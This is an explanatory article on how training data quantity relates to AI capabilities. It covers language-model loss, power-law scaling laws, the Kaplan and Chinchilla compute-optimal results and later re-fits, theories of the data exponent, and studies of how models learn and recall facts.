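# Training Data Quantity and the Growth of AI Capabilities

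## Data, models and capabilities: the basic ideas

Training data is the material from which an AI system learns, such as text for a language model, labelled photographs for an image classifier, or recordings of completed tasks for a robot. Developers have used more and more of it. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while the biggest models now learn from tens of trillions, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). Researchers have measured how a model's errors shrink as its data grows, and people use those measurements to plan training runs and predict what future systems will be able to do. Whether the measurements are reliable enough for these uses depends on several separate relationships, which are easy to confuse.

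### How a language model learns from text

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the words "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four continuations. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The next word in the original text is "all". The preceding words and the token that actually followed them make up one training example. Nobody has to label the examples, because the correct next token is already in the text. Each word after the first provides an example, so the six words "So long and thanks for all" provide five.

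Loss measures how badly the model predicted. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.44 for "all" means a loss of 0.82. If the text had continued with "that", the loss would have been 2.53. A model that put all its probability on the correct token would have a loss of zero.

The model calculates the probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. Training runs this calculation on a batch of examples and averages the losses. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce that average, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would. After one step, the probability of "all" might be 0.46 and the loss 0.78. The process repeats over the whole body of text. Researchers then measure the loss on text held back from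 training, because a model can do well on familiar passages by memorising them.

Predicting text well sometimes requires knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin's examples include "The square root of 4 is 2" and a sentence that says Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. A model can lower its loss on the first by learning some arithmetic and on the second by learning a literary fact. It can also lower its loss on a sentence beginning "The professor said that he" by learning an undesirable association between professors and men.

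Developers do most of this training in one long stage, called pretraining, on broad data that comes largely from the web. They then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of data chosen for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning can use the same training method as pretraining. For example, to adapt a model to legal text, a developer starts from the pretrained parameters and continues next-token prediction on contracts and judgments. Other fine-tuning data pairs instructions with good responses. A downstream task is any task on which people test or use the model after pretraining. Transfer means that the model applies what it learned from one kind of data to a different kind of task. A model can also learn a task from a few examples in its input without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning.

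Systems that don't produce text can be trained in much the same way. In robotics, a policy is the model that turns sensor readings into actions. It often learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of a task being done, such as a person steering a pair of robot arms to fold a shirt. The policy predicts the next movement, as Potter explains, and training reduces the gap between the prediction and the recorded movement. In search, a dense retriever turns queries and documents into lists of numbers, and training brings the numbers for a query closer to those for the documents that answer it.

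### What a power law means in numbers

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or performance, to the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power spent. For data, the usual form is a power law with a floor:

L(D) = E + A / D^b

D is the amount of data and L is the loss on unseen examples. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited data and model size. Some of it comes from the task itself, because a sentence often has several equally reasonable continuations, and no amount of training data can determine which one the writer chose. A is a constant fitted to the particular problem. The exponent b determines how fast the loss falls toward E as D grows.

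Ten times more data divides the error above the floor by 10^b, so about 79% of that error remains if the exponent b is 0.1 and about 50% if it is 0.3. Suppose a model trained on 1 billion tokens has a loss of 3.0 and the floor is 2.0.

| Training tokens | Loss if b = 0.1 | Loss if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 billion | 2.79 | 2.50 |
| 100 billion | 2.63 | 2.25 |
| 1 trillion | 2.50 | 2.13 |

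Halving the error above the floor takes about ten times as much data at the higher exponent and about a thousand times as much at the lower one. For a given exponent, each tenfold increase in data removes the same fraction of the remaining error above the floor, so the absolute gains shrink.

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the error above the floor follows a straight line. Predictions made by extending the line are only as reliable as the assumption that it stays straight. The floor is also an estimate, since measurements rarely come close to it, and curves with quite different floors can fit the same points about equally well.

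### Four quantities behind "more data"

A claim that a model had more data may refer to the total tokens processed in training, including repeats, or to the unique data, which counts each distinct piece once. A developer who makes four passes, or epochs, through 100 billion tokens of unique data processes 400 billion tokens in total. Even the amount of unique data is hard to determine for web text, because the same text appears on many pages. Developers try to remove these duplicates before training.

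Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed for a standard language model. For a model with 1 billion parameters, processing 400 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations. Doubling the parameters to 2 billion doubles the compute without adding any data. A chart of error against compute therefore does not show on its own how much of the improvement came from data.

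Diversity has no agreed unit. Jurafsky and Martin describe two public collections of English text: C4, with 156 billion tokens, which seems to consist largely of patents, Wikipedia and news, and Dolma, with three trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code, books and social media. Dolma is about nineteen times larger, but for some purposes size is irrelevant. Computer code was filtered out of C4, so a model trained only on C4 would be exposed to almost no code, however many passes it made through the data.

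### The chain from data to forecasts

The argument that more data will make AI more capable has several steps. More data lowers loss, lower loss improves ability on downstream tasks, and that ability improves performance in applications such as search engines or warehouse robots. Forecasters then extend past trends into the future. Each step concerns a different measurement, so a strong result at one does not prove anything about the next.

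A model's loss can fall without its answers improving. Suppose a model answering a quiz question gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.5 and the right answer 0.1. Further training raises the right answer's probability to 0.3 but leaves the wrong one at 0.5. The loss falls from 2.30 to 1.20, but the model's top choice is still wrong. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes some tasks on which accuracy rises steadily with scale, others on which it levels off, and a few on which it gets worse. The paper adds that two models can have the same average loss but make errors on different tokens, which may mean they have different abilities.

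A model that answers hard questions or predicts accurately on average may still fail at a practical task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found leading systems that could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Similarly, a robot policy may closely match recorded movements on average but drop a glass if its few bad predictions come as it grips the glass.

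Forecasting also requires assuming that whatever drove a trend will keep driving it. Data was never the only driver. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent gains to techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power on each answer. They consider a plateau, continued progress at current rates and a dramatic acceleration all plausible through 2030.

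### Early evidence, 2001 to 2019

Around 2000, researchers in language processing mostly compared algorithms on fixed collections of a million words or fewer. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) wanted to improve a grammar checker, and they tested existing methods on far more text before trying to design better ones. They chose the task of picking between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than", because well-edited text already contains the right answers and needs no hand labeling. They trained four learning algorithms on up to 1 billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem, and tested them on held-out *Wall Street Journal* text. Accuracy rose by roughly equal amounts with each tenfold increase in data and was still rising at a billion words.

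*Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, reported that their worst learner with about 20 million words beat their best with 1 million. The ranking also changed with scale. A very simple method that counts neighbouring words was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. The field had picked its best methods at a million words, so those choices might not hold with more data.

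More text could not fix every error. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the mistakes that one learner still made after training on a billion words. They attributed 57% to informative words missing from its training data, which more data could fix, and 42% to ambiguity that its features could not resolve with any amount of data. Correct labels mattered too. In one experiment, they started with 1 million correctly labelled words and let the classifiers label further text automatically. Accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million extra words, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million. A billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8%. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* tested their wider claim and found that even a billion words did not produce stable frequency estimates for some individual words.

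By 2006 Google had released word-sequence counts from a trillion words of uncorrected web text. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, argued from such collections that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models". Rare cases together make up much of what appears on the web, so a method that discards them loses a good deal of information. The paper also cites a program that fills gaps in photographs with pieces of other photographs, which did poorly with thousands of pictures to draw on and quite well with millions. The paper is an essay based on examples, with no measured curve of performance against data quantity. Its advice to use plentiful unlabelled text anticipated pretraining. Its preference for counting words over learning abstract representations has held up less well, since neural language models depend on such representations.

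The systematic measurements came from Baidu, the Chinese technology company. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) divided large datasets into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched at each size for the model that did best on held-out data. The work used roughly 50 years of processor time. In all four fields they tried, error followed a power law in dataset size. The measured exponents were much smaller than the 0.5 or 1 that theory had mostly predicted. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the exponents.

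| Task | Exponent | Error left after 10× data | Data needed to halve error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 0.066 | 86% | about 36,000× |
| Predicting characters | 0.094 | 81% | about 1,600× |
| Translation | 0.128 | 74% | about 225× |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | about 10× |
| Image classification | 0.309 | 49% | about 9× |

Better network designs lowered the error curve without making it steeper. Two rather different networks for predicting words had almost the same exponent, which sets the steepness, and Hestness and colleagues found nothing that reliably changed it.

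The exponents in the table depend on how error is measured, so they do not show that pictures are easier to learn from than words. For the same image classifiers, the error rate on the single best guess fell with an exponent of 0.309, and the error rate on the five best guesses fell with an exponent of 0.488. These fits also have no floor term. Where a floor exists, leaving it out makes the exponent look smaller, so the exponent for words is not comparable with one from a formula that includes E.

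The power law does not hold at every dataset size. With fewer than about 25 pictures for each of 1,000 categories, the image classifiers did little better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues expected error to flatten out at the floor once datasets were large enough, but they saw this only in toy problems.

Earlier studies had let the model grow along with the data. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) treated error as a function of both data size and model size. OpenAI then obtained very similar results for language models at a much larger scale, as *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) recounts. Because of those results, which DeepMind's Chinchilla study revised in 2022, developers now calculate the size of the training set in advance.

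## How prediction error falls as training data grows

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a language model's loss depends on its size, its data and its training compute. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When only the data held a model back, its loss followed this formula:

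L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

Kaplan and colleagues' formula for data implies that doubling the data cut the loss by about 6%. Their similar formula for model size had an exponent of 0.076, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Neither formula includes an irreducible loss. They expected the curves to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it within the range they tested.

A developer who keeps enlarging a model without adding data, or adding data without enlarging the model, gets smaller and smaller gains. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty from having too little.

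*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* also describes how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. Large models learned more from each token than small ones did, so the way to reach a given loss with the least compute was to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levelled off. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. By these exponents, a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger but train it on only about 1.9 times more tokens.

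The next generation of models was consistent with this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion, but all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, argued that these models were much too large for the amount of data they had. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They described the results with one formula:

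L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from using a model too small to represent every pattern in the language. The third term is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The formula adds these two losses, so even unlimited data would not reduce the second term.

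The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the model-size term is about 0.08 and the data term about 0.16. Adding the irreducible loss of 1.69 gives a total loss of about 1.94. Doubling the data shrinks the data term by about 18% (2^-0.28 ≈ 0.82), but the total loss falls only from 1.94 to 1.91 because most of it is irreducible.

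The same calculation for Gopher gives a model-size term of 0.05, a data term of 0.25 and a total of 1.99. Gopher took about as much compute to train as the smaller model in the example would. According to the formula, Gopher's limited data added about five times as much to its loss as its limited size did.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained the smaller model, which they named Chinchilla. It predicted text better than Gopher in every category of a large test collection called the Pile. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Two other factors may have contributed to these results. Chinchilla used a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, and its training text was over four times as large as Gopher's, so it was more likely to include some of the test passages.

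Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two laws in a smaller, better-controlled experiment. For a budget of 10^21 operations, the best model size was about 4.7 billion parameters under the 2020 law and about 2.8 billion under theirs. They trained a model of each size with the same proportions and budget, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### Splitting a fixed compute budget

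Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, so at a fixed budget a developer who doubles the parameters must halve the tokens. Replacing D with C / 6N in the Chinchilla formula leaves model size as the only choice:

L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. A graph of loss against model size is therefore a valley with one lowest point. At that point, a 1% increase in parameters saves exactly as much through the model-size term as it costs through the data term:

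α × (A / N^α) = β × (B / D^β)

Combining this with the compute budget gives the best size and the best amount of data:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If the two exponents are equal, the optimal model size and number of training tokens both grow as the square root of compute. With a hundred times more compute, the optimal model is ten times larger and is trained on ten times more tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant. That ratio depends on the values of A and B.

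With their published constants, Hoffmann and colleagues obtained an optimal model size that grows as compute to the power 0.46 and an optimal amount of data that grows as compute to the power 0.54. They also used two methods that don't depend on the three-term formula. In the first, they used all their training curves to find the model with the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they trained models of various sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and fitted a parabola to loss against model size for each budget. These methods gave powers of 0.50 and 0.49 for model size, far below the 0.73 from 2020.

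The first method gave an optimal training set of about 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, and 3.7 trillion for one the size of GPT-3. The common rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these estimates, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models, so a short run ended before its learning rate had come down, and its loss was higher than it could have been.

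Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced the 2020 result using models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and then changed the set-up step by step. The best model size grew as a power of compute, and the table gives the exponent for one of their two datasets.

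| Set-up | Power for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.50 |

The reproduction starts above 0.73 because it leaves out an adjustment that Kaplan and colleagues made to their raw figure of 0.88. Matching the schedule to each run made little difference, although Hoffmann and colleagues had thought this correction essential. The last set-up reached the Chinchilla result without that correction.

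The output layer gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Warmup is the opening stage of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 experiments it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, so many small models that would ideally have finished training sooner needed extra tokens to get past it. The best number of tokens therefore barely rose as compute budgets grew, and it seemed that nearly all new compute should go into larger models.

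In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the disagreement to how each team counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model, but they make up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters. Using the Chinchilla formula, Pearce and Song calculated that Kaplan's team would have measured a power of 0.74 to 0.78 over its range of model sizes without counting embeddings. They also trained five tiny models and found a power of 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without.

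The two explanations overlap, but they give different weight to parameter counting. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, counting the output layer closed less than half of the gap. Both studies find that choices with little effect on large models distorted the results for small ones. Because the distortion shrank steadily with model size, it looked like part of the scaling law.

### What later re-fits changed

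The Chinchilla paper's three-term formula implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, but its other two methods suggested about 20. The published uncertainty was also suspiciously small. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Chinchilla Scaling* that such a precise estimate would have required about 600,000 training runs.

Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error, inflating the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The table applies both sets of constants to a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

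| | Published constants | Re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Model-size exponent, α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Model-size term | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Data term | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Fall in data term if data doubles | 18% | 22% |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The two versions of the formula give nearly the same total loss, but one implies that more data could remove twice as much of that loss as the other does. A formula can therefore fit existing models well and still poorly predict how much more data would help.

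The ratio of 70 came from the published constants, as the balance condition from the previous calculation shows. With those constants, the two sides of the equation are 0.028 for model size and 0.046 for data, so the optimal model would be smaller than Chinchilla and trained on more tokens. With the new constants, the two sides are 0.028 and 0.027, so Chinchilla is almost exactly the right size.

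The higher data exponent of 0.37 also explains the 2020 results better. The 2020 exponent was much lower, at 0.095, largely because the 2020 formula has no floor on the loss. For a very large model, the re-fitted formula implies that total loss falls with a local exponent of about 0.14 at 1 billion tokens and 0.07 at 10 billion, and the 2020 exponent lies between these values.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the reported sizes of the Chinchilla models differ from a standard calculation by as much as 15.2%. With either set of sizes, they still obtained a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. They then tested deliberate errors in the sizes. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number of parameters to every model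 made the ratio rise or fall with compute, much as leaving out embedding parameters had done in 2020.

Recent papers criticize the fitting methods. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes systematic biases in the parabola-fitting method, which arise because the loss curves are only approximately parabolic. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that a small neural network often predicted loss more accurately than the three-term formula, which they consider weakly supported by theory. Researchers still use the formula. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, applies it to three model architectures, each trained at seven sizes and at 10 to 160 tokens per parameter.

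The best ratio of training tokens to parameters can differ from 20. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which higher-quality data lowered it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the formula also assumes every token is new. It therefore misjudges runs that make many passes through the same text.

### Reasons to use far more than 20 tokens per parameter

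The Chinchilla rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute and does not include the cost of using the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has good reason to train a smaller model for longer than the rule prescribes. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that Chinchilla, at a quarter of Gopher's size, was also considerably cheaper to run. Hardware limits also favour smaller models. Kaplan and colleagues observed in 2020 that researchers usually trained smaller models for longer than was compute-efficient.

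As a rough estimate, the re-fitted formula predicts about the same loss for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (about 1,900 per parameter) as for one with 33 billion parameters trained on 660 billion tokens (20 per parameter). The smaller model takes about 5.5 times as much compute to train. But running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model needs about a quarter as much compute to run. The compute saved would equal the extra training compute after the model had processed about 12 trillion tokens.

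These figures extrapolate the formula well beyond its evidence, since the runs it is based on used at most 500 billion tokens. The direction of the trade is much more reliable than the exact break-even point. A smaller model also needs less memory, so it can run on cheaper hardware.

### From the statistics of language to an exponent

None of these fits explains why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. The exponent matters in practice because halving the data term takes about 12 times as much data if the exponent is 0.28, but less than 7 times as much if it is 0.37. If researchers knew what controlled the exponent, they might be able to raise it.

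*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) proposes that more data helps mainly by letting a model use words from further back in the text. In a children's story, the name "Lily" makes "she" more likely a few tokens later. It may also make "she" slightly more likely forty tokens later, but a model needs a lot of text to distinguish such a weak effect from coincidence.

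The derivation starts with the correlation between tokens that are n positions apart. This measures how much more or less often pairs of tokens occur at that distance than they would by chance. Cagnetta and colleagues found that its strength falls roughly as n^-β. (This β describes how correlations fade and has nothing to do with the β in the Chinchilla formula.)

A sample of D tokens also contains accidental patterns, whose strength falls as 1/√D. A model can detect a real correlation only if it is stronger than this noise. Setting n^-β equal to D^-1/2 gives the greatest distance at which correlations are detectable:

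n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The last ingredient is the value of a longer context. Even an ideal predictor that knows the previous n tokens remains uncertain about the next one, and as n grows, this uncertainty approaches its floor as n^-γ. Putting the detectable distance n* in place of n gives the loss above the floor:

L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The exponent therefore depends on two properties of the text, γ and β. A high γ means that uncertainty falls quickly as the context grows. A high β means that correlations fade quickly, so extending the context takes more data.

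Cagnetta and colleagues measured both numbers in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last two rows below are derived from these measurements.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, fall in uncertainty with context | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β, fall in correlation with distance | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
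| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Increase in usable context with 10× data | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Error above the floor left after 10× data | 65% | 72% |

They then trained small models from scratch on different amounts of each collection. The observed exponent agreed with the prediction, within the uncertainty, across all eight points of the learning curve on WikiText and up to the first ten of twelve points on TinyStories. The theory has no adjustable constant that could have been tuned to produce this agreement.

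A second test used separate learning curves for predictions based on one previous token, two previous tokens and so on. The theory gives a rescaling that should make these curves coincide, and they largely did. One type of model trained on TinyStories fitted better with a β of 0.6 to 0.7, below the measured range, and Cagnetta and colleagues did not explain why.

The theory assumes that once a correlation is detectable, the model quickly learns to use it, so that most of the remaining error comes from the limited context. The experiments support this assumption for the networks they used, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks and for methods that count word sequences.

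Measuring γ also required trained models, because long contexts are too varied to count directly. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the text from the losses of their best models. Several architectures gave consistent values, which makes it less likely that γ reflects a quirk of one network. Still, the prediction depends partly on neural-network training.

In these experiments, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept inputs of more than 100,000. Correlations in WikiText change their rate of decay at a distance of about 32 tokens, so the measured exponent may not hold for longer contexts. The plots also show total loss with no floor subtracted, which makes the exponents hard to compare with Chinchilla's.

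### Skills learned in order of frequency

Eric Michaud and others had earlier proposed that a model learns many separate skills, starting with those that are useful most often. Each skill might appear suddenly, but the average loss would fall smoothly because there are so many skills.

In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) derive the data exponent for a model of this kind. They rank features of the data from most to least common. A feature of rank r appears with a probability proportional to r^-ζ and adds an error proportional to r^-b until the model learns it. After D examples, the features down to a rank of about D^(1/ζ) have probably appeared. Adding up the errors from the remaining features gives an exponent of (b − 1)/ζ.

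If ζ and b are both 1.5, for example, the exponent is one third. With ten times as much data, the model gets about 4.6 times further down the list, and the error above the floor falls to 46% of its previous value. The derivation makes the considerable simplification that a model learns a feature the first time that feature appears in the training data.

This account explains why rare material takes so much data to learn, and researchers have proved versions of it for artificial tasks. Applying it to ordinary text is harder because researchers haven't agreed on a list of the skills involved or counted how often each one occurs. Cagnetta and colleagues avoid this problem by using correlations between tokens, which a computer can measure.

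Word frequencies follow a power law, which can also shape the effect of model size. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it and has a limited number of internal dimensions. The paper's formulas closely matched experiments on two collections of real text. The result concerns the model-size term, and because the model uses only one previous token, it can't be used to test the idea that more data extends the usable context.

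### Power laws from data that contain none

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data need to contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They built a random network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 links and generated sequences by moving from point to point along randomly chosen links. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the correlations between them followed a power law. They then trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next point. The loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 0.75 for data and 1.03 for model size.

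This rules out the claim that power-law loss always requires power-law data. It is weaker evidence against explanations of the exponent for language. Counting how often each point follows another would also give a power law, with the error above the floor falling as 1/D, so part of the improvement may come from averaging over more samples. The transformers' data exponent of 0.75 is lower than the 1 that counting gives, but higher than the exponents measured for real text.

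Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on real web text and on progressively simpler imitations of it. As the text became simpler, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. Their models had a context of only 100 tokens, so the result may not hold for large models that learn from much longer passages.

### Crowded representations and a fixed exponent

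*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) offers another explanation, based on the model's internal structure. A language model represents many more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features have to share space. This sharing, called superposition, causes errors because the features overlap. Liu and Gore argue that this part of the loss is inversely proportional to the model's width, the number of dimensions it uses for each token. Another part is inversely proportional to the number of layers. Together, the two parts produce an exponent of one third for model size.

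Liu and Gore explain the effect of data through a mechanism separate from crowding, which does not directly involve data. A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. As the model becomes confident in the right tokens, softmax weakens the training signal, so each further improvement takes longer. They calculate that the loss above its floor falls as training time to the power of minus one third. When a model makes only one pass through its data, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the data exponent is also one third.

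The two published estimates of the exponent for Chinchilla, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of one third. Liu and Gore also found good fits to two other families of models. Their evidence includes Chinchilla models with up to 16 billion parameters, which are much larger than the small networks in the other studies. But they fixed the exponents in advance for their main fits and left out models with too little training, so a good fit doesn't show that the exponent must be exactly one third. They present the theory as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

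Cagnetta and colleagues measured different exponents for two collections of text, while Liu and Gore expect different text to change mainly the coefficient B. The two papers may describe different conditions, since Cagnetta and colleagues used enough model size and compute that only data limited their models. The disagreement matters to developers choosing data. If the exponent is always one third, a collection that halves B reduces error as much as using eight times as much data, at every scale. If better text raises the exponent, its advantage grows with the training set.

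## Which facts a model learns

The exponents for language models describe average loss, which is a poor measure of whether a model has learned any single fact, because common phrases affect it far more. Suppose the year in which a small museum opened takes up one token in a million tokens of test text. A model that raises its probability for that token from 0.001 to 0.9 has learned to recall the year reliably, but its average loss falls by only about 0.000007.

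A model's recall of facts can worsen even when its loss does not. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a model with 1 billion parameters that was trained further on the same documents for 100 passes. Its loss on text fell and then levelled off, but its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. It is unusual to train for so many passes on a small collection.

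### Counting how often a model met a fact

Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that a model answered a question more accurately when more of its training documents mentioned the relevant entity. In *NanoKnow* (2026), Gu, Jedidi and Lin confirmed this with nanochat, a family of small models whose entire training text is public. They took about 14,000 questions from two public collections and searched the 97 million training documents for the answers. They then used another language model to check that each document they found actually answered the question.

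Models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate when over 50 documents gave the answer as when only one to five did. When a search found no supporting document, one of these models was right less than 2% of the time.

The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no effect of frequency. Gu and colleagues suggest these models had too little capacity to memorise facts. But the models also failed about 98% of the time when given a passage containing the answer, so they may have been unable to answer questions at all. Models of similar size in other studies do recall frequent facts.

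*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labelled the people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on the text. The best predictor of recall was the number of passages that mention both the subject of a fact and its answer. Accuracy reached 66% on facts with many such passages but was only 7.4% over the whole test, which consists mostly of obscure facts.

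Models also forget facts. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 training steps and counted a fact as forgotten if the model got it right at one test and wrong at the next. Forgetting was more common among frequent facts, partly because a model can only forget what it has learned. The rate reached 5.2% for facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages between tests. Wording may also matter, since among these very frequent facts, the ones the model got right had more often appeared with both entities named explicitly.

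In *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), Christoph, Ploner and colleagues trained eight models on the same Wikipedia text. The models had four different designs and between 172 million and 432 million parameters. In a multiple-choice test, each model assigned a probability to every version of a sentence such as "The capital of Uganda is ...", and the most probable version counted as its answer. The researchers fitted a power law in which the chance of a wrong answer falls as more sentences mention both entities in the fact. The exponents were between 0.084 and 0.120, so ten times as many such sentences would still leave 76% to 82% of the errors.

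The two Wikipedia studies differ on which facts larger models learn better. Gottesman and colleagues found that size helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages and did little for rarer ones. Christoph and colleagues found that size helped with facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions and made no consistent difference above that. The thresholds explain some of this difference, since a fact with 300 mentions is frequent in one study and infrequent in the other. The type of test probably matters too, because a model that has learned a fact only weakly may be able to pick the right answer from a list but not produce it unprompted.

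### A formula for recall

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 much larger models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million published works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32.

An automated service looked up each of the 8,913 references the models produced and compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier with public records. Wrong details lowered the score. Another language model judged whether the reference was relevant, and multiplying the two results gave a recall score between 0 and 1. Human reviewers agreed with the service on 94% of 301 ratings and found no invented reference that it had accepted. Smith co-founded the company behind the service, so the other authors ran the human review and excluded Smith's ratings.

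The main analysis covers 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their scores follow this formula:

recall = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of published works on the topic. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) stays near 0 at first, rises steeply and then flattens near 1. The table gives the scores that the formula predicts.

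| Parameters | 100 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

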